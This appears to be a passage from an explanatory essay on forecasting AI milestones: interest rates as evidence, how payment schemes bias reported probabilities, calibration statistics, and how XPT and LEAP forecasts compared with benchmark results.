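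### Interest rates as a forecast

If many people made that trip to the bank, interest rates would rise. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI soon should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt they will be alive. But real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or the markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

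If doubling a person's spending halves the value of a dollar to her, a standard approximation puts the real interest rate at roughly her impatience plus the growth in her spending plus the annual risk of extinction. With 1% for impatience, 2% for growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. If everyone expected 2% growth and a 50% chance of extinction within 15 years, spread evenly at about 4.5% a year, the rate would be about 7.5%.

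*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses the same evidence to argue that investors think transformative AGI is improbable. It also looks at the prices of different assets. If investors expected AGI, companies it could replace should lose value, while companies that supply what it needs should gain. These prices help because high interest rates alone can't show whether investors expect riches or disaster.

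Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth matters for the weighting formula. If AI cures diseases but leaves people's other spending much as it was, a dollar may be worth as much to them as before, or even more because they will have more years of life to pay for. They would then have little reason to borrow today, even if they were certain the cures were coming.

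Maresca's model predicts a larger rise in interest rates than the usual argument does. In the baseline cases, one-year rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without competition for control of AI labour. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence against a transformation soon. But the result depends on wealth determining who controls AI labour, and investors who don't expect this have no reason to act on it.

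The organiser therefore has the same problem with interest rates as with Hana's report. A low rate may mean investors think a transformation is unlikely, or that they think it is likely but won't change what a dollar is worth to them. Prediction markets have this problem too. Schlag and colleagues cite simulations in which market prices generally failed to match traders' average belief when beliefs were correlated with wealth, attitudes to risk or how heavily traders discounted the future. Traders who expect AI to transform the world soon probably differ from others in some of these ways.

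### Waiting for the money

An organiser who asks in 2026 whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2041 could promise to pay everyone in early 2042. The wait reduces w₁ and w₀ by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the formula and honesty remains the best strategy. But at 5% interest, $100 due in 15 years is worth about $48 today, so with a $100 stake, a ten-point misreport costs about 48 cents in today's money instead of $1.

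Paying as soon as the milestone arrives is more generous but distorts the answers. Suppose a respondent believes the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and that if it does, it will arrive in about five years. She would be paid ten years earlier if it arrives than if it doesn't. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar paid if the milestone arrives is worth 1.63 times as much to her as a dollar paid if it doesn't, so her best report is 62%. If she has credit-card debt at 20%, her best report is 86%.

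Slow settlement can have the opposite effect. If a judge takes two extra years to confirm a mathematical proof, the organiser pays later for a yes than for a no. At 5% a year, a respondent who believes 50% should report about 48%. As with the price list, the solution is to pay on a single date, late enough for the slowest plausible settlement. Doubts about whether the organiser will still exist by then also affect both outcomes equally, unless the respondent thinks the milestone itself could put the organiser out of business.

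Paying on the same date in either outcome removes only the distortion from waiting. If Hana expects to be five times richer by 2042 in only one outcome, her best report is still 17%.

### How much it matters with a few dollars at stake

The formula gives the same percentages for a $1 stake and a $100 stake, but the respondent gains less by following it when the stake is smaller. Here is what the best misreport is worth with $10 at stake, in dollars as the respondent would value them if the event didn't happen.

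| Respondent | Belief | Best report | Gain over an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, whose fares would fall | 70% | 75% | 3 cents |
| Engineer, whose shares would rise | 60% | 43% | 21 cents |
| Hana, who would be five times richer | 50% | 17% | 67 cents |

If the organiser pays for one of five questions at random, the average gains are a fifth as large. Few respondents will imagine their finances in two different futures to earn 4 cents, and most of the Pittsburgh students who saw the payoffs got a much easier calculation wrong. But respondents can hedge without calculating. The driver may simply like the idea of getting some money if robot taxis take her passengers, and in the experiment on outside bets, people who had bet more gave more biased reports.

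An organiser can test how many respondents adjust their answers by deliberately making money worth more in one outcome. According to Healy, adding a different fixed sum in each outcome doesn't change the best report under the quadratic rule, as long as the penalty for error stays on the same scale, so the test changes that scale. Respondents report the probability that a fair coin will land heads, and the organiser pays them under the quadratic rule, up to $20 if it lands heads and up to $10 if it lands tails. Someone who maximises her expected payment should report 67%, which earns her about 42 cents more on average than reporting 50%. A second group gets the same maximum in both cases, so the organiser can see how far answers differ from 50% for other reasons.

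If the first group's average is about 2 points higher than the second's, roughly one person in ten made the full adjustment. In a panel entirely of people like Hana, the same share would lower the average forecast by only about 3 points, from 50% to 47%. The share will probably be smaller in a real poll about AI, where respondents have to imagine how much they will need the money instead of reading the two sums on a screen. It could be larger for experts who own millions of dollars in stock, so the organiser should test them separately.

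## How paid polls on AI milestones have scored

With coin tosses, an organiser can check the same day whether a payment distorts the answers, but AI forecasts take much longer to resolve. Forecasters have competed for money on AI questions since at least 2021, and enough of those questions have resolved to compare the forecasts with the results. AI has mostly progressed faster than the forecasters expected. What we can conclude about the forecasters, or about their pay, depends on how many independent tests those results provide.

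### How to check calibration

The organiser groups the panel's forecasts for settled questions by similar probability, then compares the average forecast in each group with the share of that group's events that happened.

| Group | Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Even | 20 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Likely | 20 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

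The average gap is 8.3 points. Unlikely events happened more often than the panel expected and likely events less often, so its probabilities look too extreme. But luck alone could explain this. With 20 independent questions in each group, a perfectly calibrated panel would have an average gap of about 7.6 points.

The organiser can also split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + base-rate term − discrimination.

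The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency. If b is the share of all events that happened, the base-rate term is b(1 − b), and discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. The formula is exact when all forecasts in a group are equal, as they were for Adam, Beth and Carla, who forecast the same ten milestones.

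| | Calibration error | Base-rate term | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Beth | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Carla only has to state her forecasts more boldly, while Beth needs better information.

For quantile forecasts, the organiser counts how often the outcome falls outside the range. Over many questions, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below the 25% quantile and about a quarter above the 75% quantile.

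### When twenty questions are worth three

Suppose a panel gives 80% to each of 20 independent events. If the panel is well calibrated, the share that happens will vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points, which gives a 95% range of about ±18 points. The organiser therefore has no good reason to doubt the panel's calibration if only 13 of the 20 events happen. Narrowing the range to ±5 points would take about 250 questions.

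AI milestones are not independent, because one better method of training models can raise the scores on many benchmarks at once. Suppose the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. For two events that each have an 80% chance, this means that if one fails to happen, the chance of the other falls to 56%. The information in n such questions equals that in

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.3)

independent ones. For 20 questions this is 20/6.7, or about three. The uncertainty grows to roughly ±45 points, so even eight events out of 20 would be within the range for a calibrated panel.

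Adding questions helps little when they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand carry no more information than 3.3 independent ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. This is a good idea, but an organiser would learn more from asking ten questions a year for ten years than from asking a hundred about the same year.

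The organiser should also check calibration on each subject separately, because a panel can look well calibrated across politics, sport and technology while being badly wrong about AI. EconoTimes reported a study of a million settled questions that found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some important areas.

### Prizes for accuracy and persuasion

The XPT has the best published record of any paid poll that covered AI. It ran from June to October 2022 to test whether experts and superforecasters who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated the questions and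 forecast again.

Participants competed for money in teams, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gives forecasters a reason to share useful information, whereas in ordinary contests they do better by keeping it to themselves.

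*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

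Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

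### The results on AI

Four of the settled questions were about what AI systems would achieve. Three of these were about performance on the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results.

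| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each figure is best read as the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the one AI systems achieved. A low figure alone is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, even if it looks like a bad miss. A calibrated forecaster should get a figure of 10% or lower about a tenth of the time. Over many questions, her figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average of 50%.

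How surprising the averages are therefore depends on whether the four results were separate tests. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time. If they all rose and fell together, they would amount to one test, and those chances would be 25% and 10%. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the second calculation is probably closer. The experts may have been unlucky. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' average, though a 10% chance is not negligible.

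Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology.

| | Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their scores on AI and hurt them on climate. So the comparison between the groups may reflect how optimistic each was about technology and which technologies happened to advance. If more of the 38 questions had been about AI benchmarks and fewer about carbon capture, the experts might have clearly outscored the superforecasters.

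### What has happened to LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's forecasts are more recent. The institute does not appear to have published an overall score for the panel, but some of the forecasts already look wrong.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Later sets may be harder, but the question resolves to the best score, so the result can no longer be below 33%.

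A reader's comment on the article makes the miss look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the collective total. The median forecast of 14% was almost exactly two of the 15, one more than any single model had solved.

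Luck also matters with so few problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem will solve at least five of the 15 (33%) about 16% of the time. In ten independent attempts, it has about an 83% chance of doing so at least once. A forecaster who expects models with a true success rate of 20% should answer well above 20%, because the question is about the highest score. Some of LEAP's experts may have judged the models correctly but misjudged how high the best of many noisy scores would be.

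FrontierMath scores have also risen faster than the panel's forecasts seemed to imply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score for 2025 as 40.7%, which is probably close to the figure that will be used to resolve LEAP's forecasts for the first date. The baseline in April 2025 was 19%, and the median expert expected 55% at the start of 2028. The best model therefore made 60% of the expected gain in about a quarter of the time.

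The 2028 forecast now looks far too low as a prediction of mathematical ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 98% on the corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes as research-level mathematics. LEAP's question excludes that tier and will be resolved using the uncorrected problems, so the forecast may score better than its accuracy about mathematical ability warrants.

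METR's time horizon came close to its end-of-2026 forecast within weeks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In the survey that closed on 11 May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the horizon would be at an 80% success rate. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May. The forecast will be too low if the horizon grows another 10% before the year ends.

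LEAP's questions are correlated, as the XPT's are. Programming, mathematics and long tasks all become easier for models that reason better, so three forecasts that were too low are much weaker evidence than three independent mistakes would be.

### Earlier contests and unpaid surveys

In 2021, before either project, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a paid contest to forecast scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters were already systematically underestimating progress. Actual performance was in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning that they had thought such high scores very unlikely.

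The XPT's participants forecast performance on the MATH benchmark a year after Steinhardt's forecasters did, and they also gave low probabilities to what happened. Some of the progress that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters also counted towards the XPT's outcome, so the two failures aren't entirely independent. But the XPT's participants had an extra year to learn from the first surprise.

The AI Impacts surveys provide a rough comparison with people who had no money at stake on their accuracy. The combined forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nobody can score either forecast yet, but the 13-year change suggests that the researchers had also been surprised by how quickly AI was improving. Some of the change could be because different people answered.

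There is no sign that only people paid for accuracy underestimated AI, or that payment prevented it. A fair comparison would need paid and unpaid respondents to answer the same questions at the same time. We can't rank a researcher's forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task against a superforecaster's 9.3% probability for a MATH score.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Participants in the XPT underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general difficulty in imagining rapid improvement doesn't seem to explain their errors. Not everyone has underestimated AI, either. In the survey of 2025 forecasts reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, less than a percentage point below the result. The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software.

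Those respondents may have learned from the earlier misses. They were also forecasting less than a year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting almost three years ahead. If a benchmark score is growing quickly, a small mistake about its growth rate leads to a large error in the predicted score after three years.

Shared assumptions better explain many of the misses. In the XPT, participants who expected little growth in spending on the largest AI models argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million, that growth could not continue for many more years, and that large companies were cutting costs. If most of a panel accepts a plausible but mistaken argument, most of its forecasts will share the error, and so will the median.

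The payment itself seems unlikely to have pushed forecasts down. Risk aversion, the most familiar distortion, moves answers towards 50%, so a superforecaster who wrote 2.3% for Olympiad gold should have believed something even lower. Hana reported low because an AI milestone would make her rich and money less valuable to her, but that reason hardly applies to a reading test.

Prizes for the best forecasters are a more plausible explanation. They can reward exaggeration towards 0% or 100%, so a forecaster who thought Olympiad gold had a 10% chance might have written 2% to beat her rivals. On most of the XPT's questions about unlikely events, this would have improved her score because the events didn't happen. But we can't tell from the tournament whether a forecaster who wrote 2% was exaggerating or believed it.

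It is also possible that the payment worked as intended and the answers were honest. Even a perfect payment rule can only get people to report what they believe or do more research, and nobody in 2022 could have looked up the MATH scores of 2025.

### Why the record can't show what payment did

The XPT, LEAP and Steinhardt's contest all offered money for accuracy, but none randomly assigned some people to a flat fee for comparison.

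The XPT's public sample can't serve as the missing comparison group. Its members were less accurate, but they also lacked the experts' training and the superforecasters' record, and they hadn't spent four months discussing the questions with either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* confirms that the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. So even a comparison with equally skilled people paid a flat fee would have combined the effects of both rewards and the four-month debate.

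Comparing the XPT with LEAP wouldn't help either. The panels differ, LEAP's members answer alone, and LEAP began three years later, after ChatGPT had changed what most people thought AI could do. If LEAP proves more accurate, any of these differences could be the reason.

A randomised experiment would fix most of this, but correlation between AI outcomes would still limit what it could show. Suppose payment raises the average forecast for a group of milestones from 20% to 30%. If they all happen, the average forecast's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.49. If none of them happens, it worsens from 0.04 to 0.09. Payment would look helpful in a year of rapid progress and harmful in a slow one, even though it had the same effect on the answers. One survey is enough to find out whether payment changes forecasts, but finding out whether it makes them more accurate takes several years, or questions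 on many subjects.

### Median, mean or weighted average

A panel's published accuracy also depends on how the organiser combines its answers. In the XPT, the median improved on individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the formula that assumed no change, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

LEAP usually reports medians, but it uses means for the three scenarios of AI progress because a panel's median answers needn't add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which the simple median performs well in many settings. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives Brier scores for the same human forecasts combined by mean and by median.

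| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1123 |
| Public | 0.1450 | 0.1586 |

The choice between mean and median made about ten times as much difference for the public, probably because more of its members gave extreme answers, which affect the mean much more than the median. Suppose nine people give an event a 5% chance and a tenth gives it 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the event doesn't happen, the median scores better, 0.003 against 0.020. But if the tenth person knew something and the event happens, the mean scores better, 0.74 against 0.90. For a result like Olympiad gold, which most people thought unlikely, the mean may well have been the better choice.

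A third method gives more weight to people with a good record. The three methods would give different headline figures for LEAP's forecast that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert said 60%, a quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and a quarter said more than 81%. The mean must therefore be between about 43% and 68%, and placing each quarter of the panel at the middle of its range gives an estimate of 55%.

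Suppose the experts above the median also did better on earlier questions about AI, and the organiser counts each of them twice. The weighted mean is then 64%. If the question settles as yes, which now seems very likely, the results would be as follows.

| Method | Panel's forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Mean (estimated) | 55% | 0.20 |
| Accuracy-weighted mean (assumed weights) | 64% | 0.13 |

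All three come from the same answers, so an organiser who picks the method after the outcome can make the panel look better or worse. The method should be part of the published rules, like the settlement source.

Another problem with averaging is that combining well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one, as Murphy and colleagues note. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a separate clue that makes it 80% likely. Each is right to say 80%, so their average is 80%, but someone with both clues would say 94%. An organiser could correct for this by moving the average further from 50%. That would have made the XPT's forecasts on AI worse, because the forecasters shared a mistake instead of holding separate clues.

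Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can fail in the same way. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and *AIA Forecaster* warns that skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Weighting the XPT's two groups equally gives an average probability of 17.2% for the four AI results. Giving the superforecasters double weight because of their record lowers it to 14.7%.

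Using only AI questions to set the weights would avoid that mistake but could introduce another. If AI keeps beating expectations for a few years, optimists will get more weight, including those who were optimistic for bad reasons. When progress slows, the weighted average will then adjust more slowly than a plain median.

Accuracy on benchmarks may also be a poor guide to accuracy on more distant events. In the survey Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect high scores and still think such intelligence is decades away, because passing tests is not the same as doing people's jobs. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on benchmarks can't settle that disagreement about timing. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of extinction or other disasters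 by 2100, so weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the combined forecasts of those risks very little.
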